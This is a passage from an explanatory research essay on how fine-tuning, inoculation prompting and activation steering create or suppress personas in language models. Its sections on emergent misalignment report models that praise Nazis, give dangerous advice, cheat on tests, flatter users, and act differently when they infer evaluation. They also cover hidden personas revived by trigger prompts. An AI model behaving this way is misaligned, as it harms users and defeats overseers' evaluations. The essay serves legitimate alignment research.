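Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. When training could change only three neighbouring layers (successive stages of the model's calculation), an unsafe persona spread more steeply if those layers were early than if they were deep.

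Suppose a is −1 and two models both show the persona 84% of the time on their training topics. If b is 1 for one model and 0.5 for the other, the first shows the persona on 50% of questions about other topics and the second on about 31%. These numbers are invented, but a researcher could match two fine-tunes perfectly on the training topics in this way and still compare a strong persona with a weak one on the test.

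The two sets of training answers should also be equally varied. If half of Clara's answers open with "I'm so sorry you're going through this" and the sham's openings all differ, Clara's model may become repetitive for reasons unrelated to kindness. Training on a narrow set of texts can also leave traces of their subject in a model's activations, even when it is processing unrelated text.

### When matching removes the persona

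Matching the two sets of training answers on every measurable feature can remove the persona being tested. A gentle character asks more questions, chooses softer words and spends more of her answer on the patient's feelings. If the researcher edits her training answers until they match the sham's on all of these, the model may have no gentleness left to learn. A null result would then show only that two nearly identical sets of answers produce similar models.

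Matching how far training moved each model has the same drawback. Gentleness may require a bigger change than neutral rewording, and stopping Clara's training early to match the distances would make Clara less gentle. Ibrahim and colleagues saved copies of their models throughout training, so one could plot errors against warmth. But warmth and the amount of training rise together, so a sham would need to be tested at the same points.

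Researchers can also run the experiment at several levels of matching. Suppose Clara's error rate is four points higher than the sham's when their training answers contain the same facts, three and a half points higher when the answers also have the same length, and half a point higher when they also contain the same amount of reassurance. The researchers could then say that most of the harm depends on reassurance and little on length. Whether the last comparison still involves the Clara persona depends on whether reassurance is part of that persona. If the answers were matched completely, both models would learn from exactly the same text, and any difference in character would have to come from something else in their training.

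## Can training keep the answers fixed and change only the character they imply?

Two models can learn identical answers and still end up with different characters if the requests before those answers differ. Suppose both models learn to give patients the same answer, that a lump is almost certainly harmless. In the first dataset, the patients say their doctor has explained the risks, and they ask for comfort before a scan. In the second, they ask what the risks are. Only the second dataset suggests a character who puts comfort ahead of the truth. The researcher then asks both models about something unrelated, such as tax, with neither kind of request in the prompt. If the second model flatters users more, the answers alone can't explain the difference.

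The persona selection model predicts such a difference, because it treats training examples as evidence about the Assistant's character. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a character C after a request x and an answer y:

P(C | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, C) × P(C)

In an invented example, 1% of programmers are malicious. A malicious programmer leaves a security hole in a routine job half the time, and an ordinary one does so 1% of the time. One job with a hole in it raises the probability that the programmer is malicious from 1% to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. But if the client asked for the hole, and both kinds of programmer are equally likely to comply, the probability stays at 1%. Training adjusts weights and doesn't perform this calculation, so the example only shows why the request might matter.

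### Insecure code, with and without a request

Betley and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two control datasets. The secure dataset has the same requests but safe code. The educational dataset has the same insecure code, but the users ask for it and give a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class.

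The test questions, such as how to make a quick buck, were unrelated to code. Misaligned answers included praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice.

| What the user asked for | What the assistant wrote | Misaligned answers from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding help | Insecure code | About 20% |
| Insecure code, for a stated legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | None found |
| Ordinary coding help | Secure code | None found |

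These rates come from The Decoder, which also reports that the original GPT-4o never gave such answers. The amount of data mattered too, since models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

The first two rows have the same answers, so the difference between them must come from the requests. The first and third rows have the same requests, which shows that the insecure code also matters. The broad change, which researchers call emergent misalignment, occurs only when the code is insecure and the user didn't ask for insecure code.

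Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that the educational models wrote insecure code about as often as the models trained without the stated purpose. The two groups shared this narrow habit but answered unrelated questions differently, which fits the persona reading well. Researchers have also linked emergent misalignment to internal features that represent misaligned personas.

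### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting applies the same logic when training answers contain something unwanted. The developer adds an instruction that asks for it, trains on the unchanged answers, and removes the instruction before using the model.

Tan and colleagues showed this with three copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained each copy on the same maths answers, written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, but with a different system prompt. They then tested all three with a new prompt that asked only for a helpful and concise assistant.

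| System prompt during training | Answers in capitalised English | Answers in Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 2% | 0% |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 75% | 0% |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 96% |

The first model mostly learned both habits. The other two mostly learned the habit that their prompt hadn't requested, although no training answer showed that habit alone. But the result depends on the test prompt. When the test prompt didn't ask for concise answers, the model with the Spanish instruction used capitalised English only 35% of the time.

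To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This almost eliminated the broad misalignment, and the model still wrote insecure code when they removed the instruction. The method also worked on a dataset of odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which had produced some misalignment despite containing nothing harmful. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three smaller models.

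A separate paper with the same main title, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested the method on four other problems:

- programs written to pass one visible test and fail on other inputs
- restaurant ratings that depended on whether a review mentioned ambiance
- agreement with users' wrong answers in maths
- abusive replies on Reddit

In the programming experiment, every training answer was an example of cheating. But with two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before, perhaps because it still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions.

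Wording can matter a great deal. In the maths experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct." *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the experiment's benchmark to prevent shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake.

Results have been more encouraging in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 75 to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment in Anthropic's production training environments and write that the company has begun using the method to train Claude.

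The Spanish result complicates the persona reading, however. Speaking Spanish isn't evidence of a bad character, so a request for Spanish has nothing to excuse. Inoculation can apparently work without any inference about motives, so its success against malice doesn't show that the model inferred a motive.

### Describing a character without showing it

A researcher can instead state facts about a character and show none of its answers. Berglund and colleagues did this in the Pangolin experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023). The model answered in German as Pangolin with no German examples to copy, so the description must have changed how it played the character.

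Berglund and colleagues also tested the model with prompts that had not appeared in training, such as "How would Pangolin respond to this?" But training included demonstrations for other chatbots, such as Oryx, which speaks French. These may have taught the model to turn a description into behaviour. A version with no demonstrations for any chatbot would test whether descriptions alone are enough.

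Marks and colleagues describe a later case in which researchers trained Llama Nemotron on documents about itself. According to the documents, it adds type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program handles) only when someone is evaluating it. After this training, the model added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) moved the descriptions into pre-training. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Adding documents about misaligned AI increased misaligned behaviour, and adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

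This is good evidence that descriptions of AI affect how a model behaves. It is weaker evidence about the Assistant's character, because a document about a well-behaved AI presumably also describes good decisions, and a model could learn the decisions without learning anything about who makes them. One control would be to keep the same stories but make the main character a human, or an AI explicitly unlike the Assistant. If misalignment fell just as far, the effect would not depend on the model connecting the descriptions with itself.

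### A character or a cue?

A model may also tie what it learned to the wording of its training prompts. The educational models might then behave well on ordinary questions because those questions don't mention a class, whatever the models inferred about the programmer's motives.

Dubiński and colleagues tested this by adding the classroom wording to the test questions. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average when the wording was added. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. GPT-4o models trained on the educational data had a rate of only 0.3%, so the effect differs considerably between models.

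The original insecure-code model also gave misaligned answers more often when the test prompts resembled coding tasks, with the rate rising from 20% to 65%. A complete comparison would test every model with plain, coding and classroom prompts. If classroom wording made the educational model as misaligned as the insecure-code model, the educational request in its training data would only have hidden the misalignment, whereas a much lower rate would mean the request had prevented some of it.

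Inoculation can hide a character in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler's name 31% of the time when asked for its name. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." With no system prompt, seven of them gave Hitler's name at most 1% of the time. With the training instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%. Even with the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters," the Hitler persona reappeared in many answers.

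*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a made-up word in its inoculation prompts and found that negating the prompt often still produced misaligned answers, which shouldn't happen if the model is responding to the prompt's meaning. But shared words aren't the whole explanation either. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the prompts that revived the behaviour most strongly produced activations closest to those of the training context, and this similarity predicted the revival better than text similarity did.

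One control is a placebo, a training prompt with similar wording that doesn't ask for the behaviour. Tan and colleagues' placebo described a model that writes code for users but left out the sentence about subtle errors, and it did not reduce emergent misalignment. Unrelated instructions also did much worse than inoculation in Wichers and colleagues' experiments.

Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that training with a fixed, irrelevant prompt can by itself stop a habit from spreading to cases where that prompt is absent. In their insecure-code experiment, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment, and rewording the inoculation prompt throughout the training data removed its benefit. They used weaker models and trained only once per condition, but at least some of the apparent benefit of inoculation seems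 to come from removing a familiar prompt at test time.

Restoring the training prompt for the test avoids this problem. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that some of the protection remained even then. The paper tested three small models, but its result is the best evidence that inoculation does more than attach the behaviour to a cue.

Tan and colleagues came close to keeping the wording fixed while changing what it implied. They first taught Qwen 2.5 7B that Alice speaks German and Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it further on German answers. When the system prompt in the second round was "You are a helpful assistant", the model started speaking German as Bob too. When it was "You are Alice", the model kept speaking Spanish as Bob. Without the first round, the Alice prompt didn't stop German from spreading to Bob, so the prompt's wording alone wasn't enough.

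However, skipping the first round also meant that the model never learned to answer in Spanish as Bob or to choose a language by name. A cleaner control would keep the first round but teach the model that Alice speaks French. If Bob still answered in Spanish after the German training, a name in the prompt would be enough to protect his Spanish. If he switched to German, the protection would depend on the model already expecting German from Alice.

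### Obedience and lost safeguards

The educational data might also protect a model by teaching it to follow instructions. The model would learn to write bad code when asked and otherwise behave as usual. Instruction-following could also explain why some prompts bring misalignment back, since the model might only be following an instruction it infers from the prompt.

The control for the second possibility is to give the same prompt to the model before fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues did this with "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity," which doesn't ask for anything harmful. Under this prompt, the educational models gave some misaligned answers, but the original model gave none. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) has another result that simple obedience doesn't explain. In one experiment, models scored 90.6 out of 100 for using capital letters under the inoculation prompt they had trained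 with, but 14.0 under other requests for capitals.

To test whether obedience protects the model, a researcher could add harmless examples of the assistant following unusual requests exactly to the insecure code that nobody requested. The comparison model would need the same amount of ordinary chat data instead, because chat data has a large effect by itself. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed 10% helpful chat with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, but still gave them 25% of the time when a system prompt resembled the coding data. If following unusual requests reduced misalignment more than ordinary chat did, obedience would be a plausible explanation.

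Fine-tuning might instead have removed the model's safeguards without giving it a new character. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that the insecure-code model lost the controls added in post-training and reverted to its default behaviour. This doesn't easily explain why training on the same code did so little damage when the user had openly asked for insecure code, unless such a request also protects the safeguards. The natural control is a model trained to comply with harmful requests. If it also says it wants to rule over humans when asked about something else, weak safeguards may be enough to explain the result.

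### Was there less to learn?

The hardest rival to separate from the persona reading is that a request makes the answer less surprising, so training changes the model less. For a one-word answer y, training reduces the loss

L = −log p(y | x)

where p is the probability the model gives to that answer after request x. The strength of the push on the answer's score is 1 − p. If the model gives the answer a probability of 1%, the push is 0.99. If a request has already raised the probability to 60%, the push is only 0.40. Repeated over thousands of examples, this could leave one model much less changed than the other.

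This explanation has decent support. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate prompt produced the unwanted behaviour before training, and how well it prevented the behaviour when they trained with it. The two measures had correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of their five tests. In the fifth, none of the prompts made the model cheat before training, yet some still worked well at preventing cheating. This may be a measurement problem, because a prompt can make cheating more likely without the model cheating in any sampled answer. Measuring the probability the model assigns to the actual training answers would be a better test.

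The "malicious, evil" prompt helps distinguish the two explanations because it works even though it supplies a guilty reason for the code. If a request works by supplying an innocent reason, this prompt should fail. In a comment on a forum post called *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the inoculation project offered a revised persona explanation, in which the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training answers, so training on them doesn't strengthen the bad persona. This fits the evidence but is very close to saying that the answers are no longer surprising.

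*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small set of added weights that produces the unwanted trait during training. Training with an adapter can suppress the trait, and it leaves fewer unexpected triggers than training with a prompt. Because an adapter doesn't include an explanation for the behaviour, this also suggests that an innocent explanation isn't necessary.

A smaller change to the model doesn't easily explain why the educational models still learned to write insecure code. If the request weakened all of the learning equally, the coding habit should have weakened too. It might have survived because the coding tests resembled the training data, whereas the broad questions required the change to spread further. A researcher could test this by training the educational model for longer, until its outputs differed from the original model's as much as those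 of the model trained without requests. If the two models were then equally misaligned on plain questions, the size of the change would explain the earlier difference in misalignment.

A stricter test would keep the answers and their probability fixed while changing the character they imply. Users in one dataset would ask for insecure code for a security class, and users in the other would ask for the same code to rob their customers. The researcher would adjust the requests until the original model assigned the same probability to the training answers in both datasets, then train one model on each and test both on unrelated questions that include neither request. The persona reading predicts that the model trained to help the thieves will behave worse. If only the improbability of the answers matters, the two models should behave the same.

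## Does steering a model's activations isolate its persona?

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing the prompt or weights. In the Clara experiment, both copies could have the same training and receive the same bare question, so neither prompt length nor training data could explain a difference in medical errors. But the researcher would still have to show that steering changed the model's warmth and didn't simply disrupt the model.

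### How steering and ablation work

At each layer, an activation is a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, which researchers treat as a point in space. The direction for warmth is the difference between two averages:

d = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Dividing d by its length gives a direction u of length one. Steering adds a multiple of u to an activation h. Directional ablation removes the part of h that lies along u.

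Steering: h′ = h + αu

Directional ablation: h′ = h − (u · h)u

The number α sets the strength of the push. Multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results gives u · h, which measures how far the activation extends along u. For this direction, we can therefore call u · h the warmth level.

In an invented example, each activation has only two numbers. Warm answers average (6, 5) and cold answers average (3, 1), so d is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The average warmth level is 7.6 for the warm answers and 2.6 for the cold ones. A new question produces the activation (2, 6), which has a warmth level of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.

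| Operation | New activation | Warmth level |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 6) | 6 |
| Steering towards warmth, α = 5 | (5, 10) | 11 |
| Steering away from warmth, α = −5 | (−1, 2) | 1 |
| Directional ablation | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0 |

Ablation sets the warmth level to zero, which has no special meaning in this example and is well below the average for cold answers. Vu and Nguyen (2025) note in *Angular Steering* that ablation fails when negative levels are meaningful, as they might be if the model used negative warmth levels to represent hostility.

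The example also shows how steering can have an off-target effect. Suppose the second number in the activation tracks how much the model elaborates. Steering towards warmth raises that number from 6 to 10, so the model may also write longer answers. Steering along u also shifts any other feature whose direction isn't perpendicular to u.

### What each operation tests

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce an effect. If steering the ordinary Assistant towards warmth raises medical errors from 12% to 18%, then steering by that amount is enough to cause the extra errors. This doesn't show that Clara's prompt causes errors in the same way. Her prompt might hardly change the model's warmth and instead cause errors by distracting the model from the question.

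Ablating a direction tests whether an effect depends on it. Suppose the model gets 18% of questions wrong with Clara's prompt, but only 12% when the researcher also ablates the warmth direction. If ablation doesn't change the error rate under the bare instruction, the prompt's effect apparently depends on that direction. If errors instead stay at 18% after ablation, the prompt may cause them through something other than warmth, or the model may also represent warmth somewhere the ablation didn't reach.

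Steering away from a trait is a weaker test than ablation of whether a behavior depends on that trait, because steering can counteract the behavior without removing its cause. For example, subtracting warmth might make a model more careful and so offset errors that had nothing to do with warmth.

Neither operation quite matches the mediated effect defined earlier, which requires setting the persona representation back to the level it would have had without Clara's training. For one direction, the formula is

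h′ = h + (m − u · h)u

where m is the warmth level of the comparison model on the same question. If m is 4, the activation (2, 6) becomes (0.8, 4.4), and its warmth level falls from 6 to 4. The researcher can then measure how much of the training effect disappears.

### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Much of this work builds on persona vectors, the trait directions that Chen and others described in 2025. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues adapted their method in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They credit Chen and others with finding that directions in the activations can govern character traits, and that post-training can shape a model's character by pushing it along those directions, often in unexpected ways.

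The first finding shows that researchers can steer a trait. The second makes mediation plausible, since training moves the model in a direction known to affect behaviour. But these findings alone don't show how much of the behaviour change comes from that movement, because training could also have changed behaviour in other ways.

Lu and colleagues looked for a direction that represents the whole Assistant persona. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and each model answered 240 questions under every prompt. They also collected 1,200 answers from each model as its usual self. They defined the direction, which they call the Assistant Axis, as the average activation for the usual answers minus the average for the roles the model fully adopted.

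In a separate analysis of the same data, Lu and colleagues looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without singling out the Assistant. They found one similar to the axis. In all three models, it ran from fantastical or unconventional characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, with the default Assistant very close to the consultant end. This similarity makes it less likely that the axis is an accident of how they set up the comparison.

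To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers chose 50 roles that the models usually play while identifying as an AI, such as lawyer and debugger, and asked questions like "What is your name?" while steering the activations. Pushing a model away from the Assistant end of the axis made it more likely to identify as the character. For example, when asked where it came from, Qwen in the role of an economist normally described its development at Alibaba, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

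These experiments show that steering along the axis can push a model out of its default character, but the character it adopts instead depends on the model. Qwen tended to become a human with a life story, Gemma tended to become a nonhuman character, and Llama was about equally likely to become either.

The closest Lu and colleagues came to testing mediation was a method called activation capping. They used prompts that assign a persona likely to comply with harmful requests, paired with questions that invite harmful answers. The models gave harmful answers to 65 to 89% of these combinations, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% when they received only the questions. Capping then stopped the activations from moving too far from the Assistant:

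h′ = h − v × min(v · h − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis and τ is the lowest value of v · h allowed. If v · h is at or above τ, the formula changes nothing. For example, if v has length one, τ is 5 and v · h is 3, the formula adds 2v to h, which raises v · h to 5. Lu and colleagues set τ close to the Assistant's average v · h and applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

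Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary of the work). It did not lower overall scores on four tests of general ability, which is evidence that it did not work by damaging the models.

In a hypothetical example, a persona prompt raises the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 75%, and capping lowers it to 30%. Capping removes 45 of the 73 percentage points the prompt added, so one might say that about 62% of the prompt's effect passes through the Assistant Axis.

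The reduction in harmful behaviour is only a rough estimate of how much of the persona prompt's effect is mediated by the capped activations. The cap uses the same minimum for every question instead of the level each question would have had without the persona prompt. It can also counteract harmful behaviour that arose by another route. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the cap after comparing many settings on these tests, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts. The result is still better evidence of mediation than steering an ordinary model, because the cap reverses much of an effect that a persona prompt produced.

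The axis also leaves out much of what distinguishes one character from another. In conversations that began with a role, models that had moved further from the Assistant were more likely to answer the next harmful question, but the correlation was only 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers, so distance from the Assistant can't be used to measure a character's values.

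### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o by training it on insecure code and on wrong advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. They wanted to know what this training had changed inside the models.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Theirs had 2.1 million directions, called features, and could use 64 at a time. They trained it on activations from the base model behind GPT-4o and then narrowed down the features in four steps:

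1. They measured each feature's average activity before and after the misaligned training, using 44 test questions, and kept the 1,000 features that had increased most.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o along each of these at the same strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
3. They tried up to 15 strengths for each of the 40, choosing the strongest that left no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
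4. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment.

Wang and colleagues named the strongest feature the "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their malicious answers.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar effects in four open models. Steering along single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned the rate of such answers in misaligned models to near its original level.

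The evidence that this feature represents a character is fairly good. In ordinary text it responds most strongly to quotes from morally questionable people. It also distinguishes jailbreak prompts that assign a persona from other jailbreak prompts, which a general feature for harmful subject matter might not do. But Wang and colleagues selected it because steering along it made answers malicious, so that effect is partly a consequence of how they chose it. The effect of suppressing it in the misaligned models is more informative, since they did not use that result to shortlist the 40 features.

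Another experiment suggests why training would strengthen the feature. Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o along it and measured how well the model predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every set of incorrect advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. A model learning the incorrect advice could therefore reduce its errors by becoming more like this character, even if the advice concerned only car maintenance.

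These results are good evidence that the feature mediates part of the training effect. They do not fully test mediation, because Wang and colleagues subtracted the direction at whatever strength kept the answers coherent instead of setting the feature back to its level in the original GPT-4o. The subtraction could have pushed the feature below that level or counteracted changes elsewhere in the model.

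No single feature reproduced the full pattern of bad behaviour in any of the fine-tuned models. Steering along the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering along a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. Resetting only the toxic persona feature to its original level might therefore remove the illegal advice but leave the false claims.

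More activity in the feature doesn't always produce visible misalignment either. When only 5% of the training answers were bad, the toxic persona feature was substantially more active, but the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. In the mixtures that Wang and colleagues tried, misalignment first appeared at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code. The feature could therefore be an early warning sign of misalignment.

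### When opposite personalities have the same effect

Steering can easily mislead without a control for the intervention itself, as an experiment on personality and ability shows. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the activity of individual neurons, the units inside a model's layers, to produce high and low levels of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. This is a different team from the one that described persona vectors.

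The researchers identified the neurons for each trait by comparing how often each neuron was active in text showing a lot of the trait and in text showing little of it. To raise a trait, they increased the activity of the neurons associated with it and suppressed those associated with its opposite. They tested ten personality conditions and a baseline with no neurons changed. All conditions used the same questions and settings, and the models always output the most probable next token, which removed random variation. The researchers concluded that any difference was "exclusively attributable to the induced persona configuration."

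This conclusion doesn't follow, because the models in the personality conditions differ from the baseline in having both a new personality and altered neurons.

The results suggest that the second difference matters a lot. All ten conditions raised the average score of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on IFEval, a test of following instructions, by 10.9 to 15.1 percentage points. They also lowered the average score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The low-extraversion condition produced the largest drop, 39.5 points from an unmodified average of about 62%.

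If raising extraversion improved instruction-following by changing the persona, lowering it should have a different, probably opposite, effect. A change in persona also does not easily explain why high and low openness and high and low neuroticism should all improve the same skill by similar amounts. A simpler explanation is that altering many neurons at once disturbs the model in a way that depends little on which trait those neurons represent.

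A disturbance could raise one score and lower another. For example, if the altered models wrote shorter answers, they might break fewer formatting rules on IFEval but leave out steps needed for the reasoning problems. Comparing answer lengths would be an easy way to check this explanation.

The difference between the high and low versions of a trait is a better measure of personality, because both versions involve altered neurons. If the disturbance is the same in both, it cancels out. Chen and colleagues also report this comparison, averaged over models and all six of their tests:

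| Trait | Score with high trait minus score with low trait, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Openness | +11.2 |
| Extraversion | +10.4 |
| Agreeableness | +6.5 |
| Conscientiousness | +5.8 |
| Neuroticism | −1.9 |

Some of these differences are large, and the differences for openness and extraversion had the same sign in about 90% of model-test combinations. So the experiment provides evidence that the choice of neurons matters. The claims about which personality helps or hurts should rest on these differences, not on the comparison with the baseline.

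Even the gaps between high and low conditions may not measure personality alone. Raising a trait may change a different number of neurons than lowering it, or change them by a different amount. If the low conditions disturb the models more, the high conditions will look better. Chen and colleagues predicted that high openness, conscientiousness and extraversion would generally help performance, and 14 of their 19 comparisons across traits matched what they expected from human psychology. More disruptive low conditions would produce the predicted results for those three traits even if the models' behavior did not resemble human personality.

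Chen and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to alter the same number of randomly chosen neurons by the same amounts. If random changes also raised IFEval scores by about 12 points, little of that gain would be left for personality to explain. If they left the scores unchanged, disturbance would be a much weaker explanation, though the similarity between opposite traits would still need explaining.

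The same control would help with their proposal to choose a personality for each question. For a new question, their method finds a similar old one and recommends every personality that answered it correctly. They count a success if at least one recommended personality answers the new question correctly, and compare this with the accuracy of the best single personality. On GPQA, a test of expert knowledge, this raised the score from 42.0% to 52.3%. But several attempts have an advantage over one, since four independent random guesses at a four-option question would include a correct one 68% of the time. A group of models with randomly altered neurons, chosen in the same way, would be a fairer comparison.

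### Controls for a steering experiment

The simplest control for steering is to apply a random vector of the same length as the warmth vector at the same layers. Repeating this with many random vectors shows how much disturbing the activations changes the outcome when the disturbance isn't aimed at a trait.

Vu and Nguyen ran a version of this test. They rotated activations within a plane defined by two directions instead of adding a direction. Rotation changes where an activation points but not its length. Rotating in the chosen plane strongly changed the behaviour they were studying, while rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on it in five of six models. This is good evidence that the choice of plane mattered in those five. The result is weaker evidence about side effects, because a random rotation could change something else without affecting the target behaviour.

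Random directions can also be too weak a control. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/√4096, or 1.6%, of its length along any particular feature. It may therefore barely affect the features the model uses, while the warmth direction affects features that occur in real answers. Directions for unrelated traits, such as formality or curiosity, are a stricter control because they also come from the model's own activations.

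Steering vectors of equal length can differ in effect from one layer to another. Vu and Nguyen show that activations tend to get larger from layer to layer, so a vector that is large relative to the activations in an early layer may be negligible in a late one. Lu et al. and Wang et al. both measured steering strength relative to the typical size of activations at the layer. A researcher could also match vectors by how much they change the model's outputs, using the same measure as for matched fine-tunes.

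These invented results show how the controls could change the conclusion about Clara. All pushes have the same length, and judges rate warmth from 0 to 10.

| Push | Warmth | Questions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 12% |
| Random directions, average | 4 | 13% |
| Unrelated traits, average | 4 | 15% |
| Towards warmth | 8 | 18% |
| Away from warmth | 2 | 14% |

Steering toward warmth adds six points of error compared with no steering, but only three compared with steering toward unrelated traits. Steering away from warmth also raises errors, which suggests that steering this strongly does some damage in either direction. The two warmth conditions differ by four points, so a reasonable estimate for the effect of warmth is three or four points rather than six.

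The researcher should repeat all of this at several strengths. If warmth causes errors, a small push should make the model slightly warmer and slightly less accurate, and both changes should grow together as the push gets stronger. If errors stay level while warmth rises, then jump once the answers become garbled, damage is the likelier cause. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, moderate steering made models take on their assigned roles, while stronger steering often produced mystical prose whatever the role. A researcher who tested only the strongest setting could have wrongly concluded that the opposite of the Assistant is a mystical persona.

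An average over questions can also hide inputs on which steering moves behaviour the wrong way. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, cite earlier work in which standard steering did this on 30 to 50% of inputs. They tested four behaviours in three models, using ten strengths and a random direction as one of the controls. On three of the four behaviours, the standard direction pushed the wrong way at most of the layers they tested.

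Azizi and colleagues attribute part of this to a few directions to which the model is extremely sensitive. These made up 1 to 5% of the steering direction's squared length, but steering along them alone tended to reverse the intended behaviour in all 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. Removing them barely changed the steering direction but improved results in all 25 tests with longer answers. Two directions for warmth could therefore be almost identical by the usual measure of similarity and still affect medical errors differently. Computing the warmth direction several times from different examples would show whether this happens.

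Fluency needs its own check, because a model that can no longer write a coherent sentence will also make medical errors. Vu and Nguyen calculated perplexity, which is high when the original model assigns a text low probability. Some steered versions of the two smallest models wrote incoherent answers with unusually high perplexity. But in persona experiments, a pirate's fluent answer would also have high perplexity if the original model normally talks like a consultant. Asking judges about coherence separately from character would help.

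Scoring rules can make a steered model look less capable than it is. In Vu and Nguyen's maths test, one model often reached the right answer but did not write it in the required format, so it scored much lower under strict marking than under lenient marking. For Clara, the researcher should score the correctness of the medical claim separately from the format of the answer.

### Accidental changes to safety behaviour

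Experimenters also need to check refusals separately. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that directions for apparently unrelated traits can overlap with the direction that governs refusal. Steering along such a trait can accidentally make a model more or less cautious, and the trait's name doesn't reliably indicate which. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) found that researchers can remove much of this side effect and keep most of the intended change, so the overlap isn't always essential to the trait.

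It is harder to claim that a steered persona is more dangerous or more careful if its direction overlaps with the refusal direction. If steering a model towards curiosity makes it refuse less, a curious character may be more willing to discuss risky subjects, or the two directions may simply overlap. Removing the overlapping part from the curiosity direction and steering again would help to separate these explanations. If the model were just as curious but refused as often as it did without steering, the overlap would be the better explanation. Lu and colleagues found that models steered towards the Assistant mostly still discussed the subject but gave harmless answers, which doesn't look like a simple increase in refusals.

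### Does ablation remove the persona?

Ablation might provide a persona-free condition. Deleting a prompt can't remove a model's character, but if the model represents that character along certain directions, removing those directions should.

The main difficulty is that a persona occupies more than one direction. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 directions to account for 70% of the variation among their roles. The Assistant was at the far end of only the first direction and somewhere in the middle on the next nine, as a real character would be on traits that don't define it. Ablating the Assistant Axis would leave the other traits largely in place, and the model would still answer with some mixture of them.

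Ablating a single trait such as warmth leaves even more of the character. An ordinary Assistant is presumably warmer to a grieving widow than to someone asking about tax. Ablation gives both conversations the same warmth level at the layers where the researcher applies it. The result may be a character who is no warmer to the widow, and most people would say that character has a cold personality rather than no personality.

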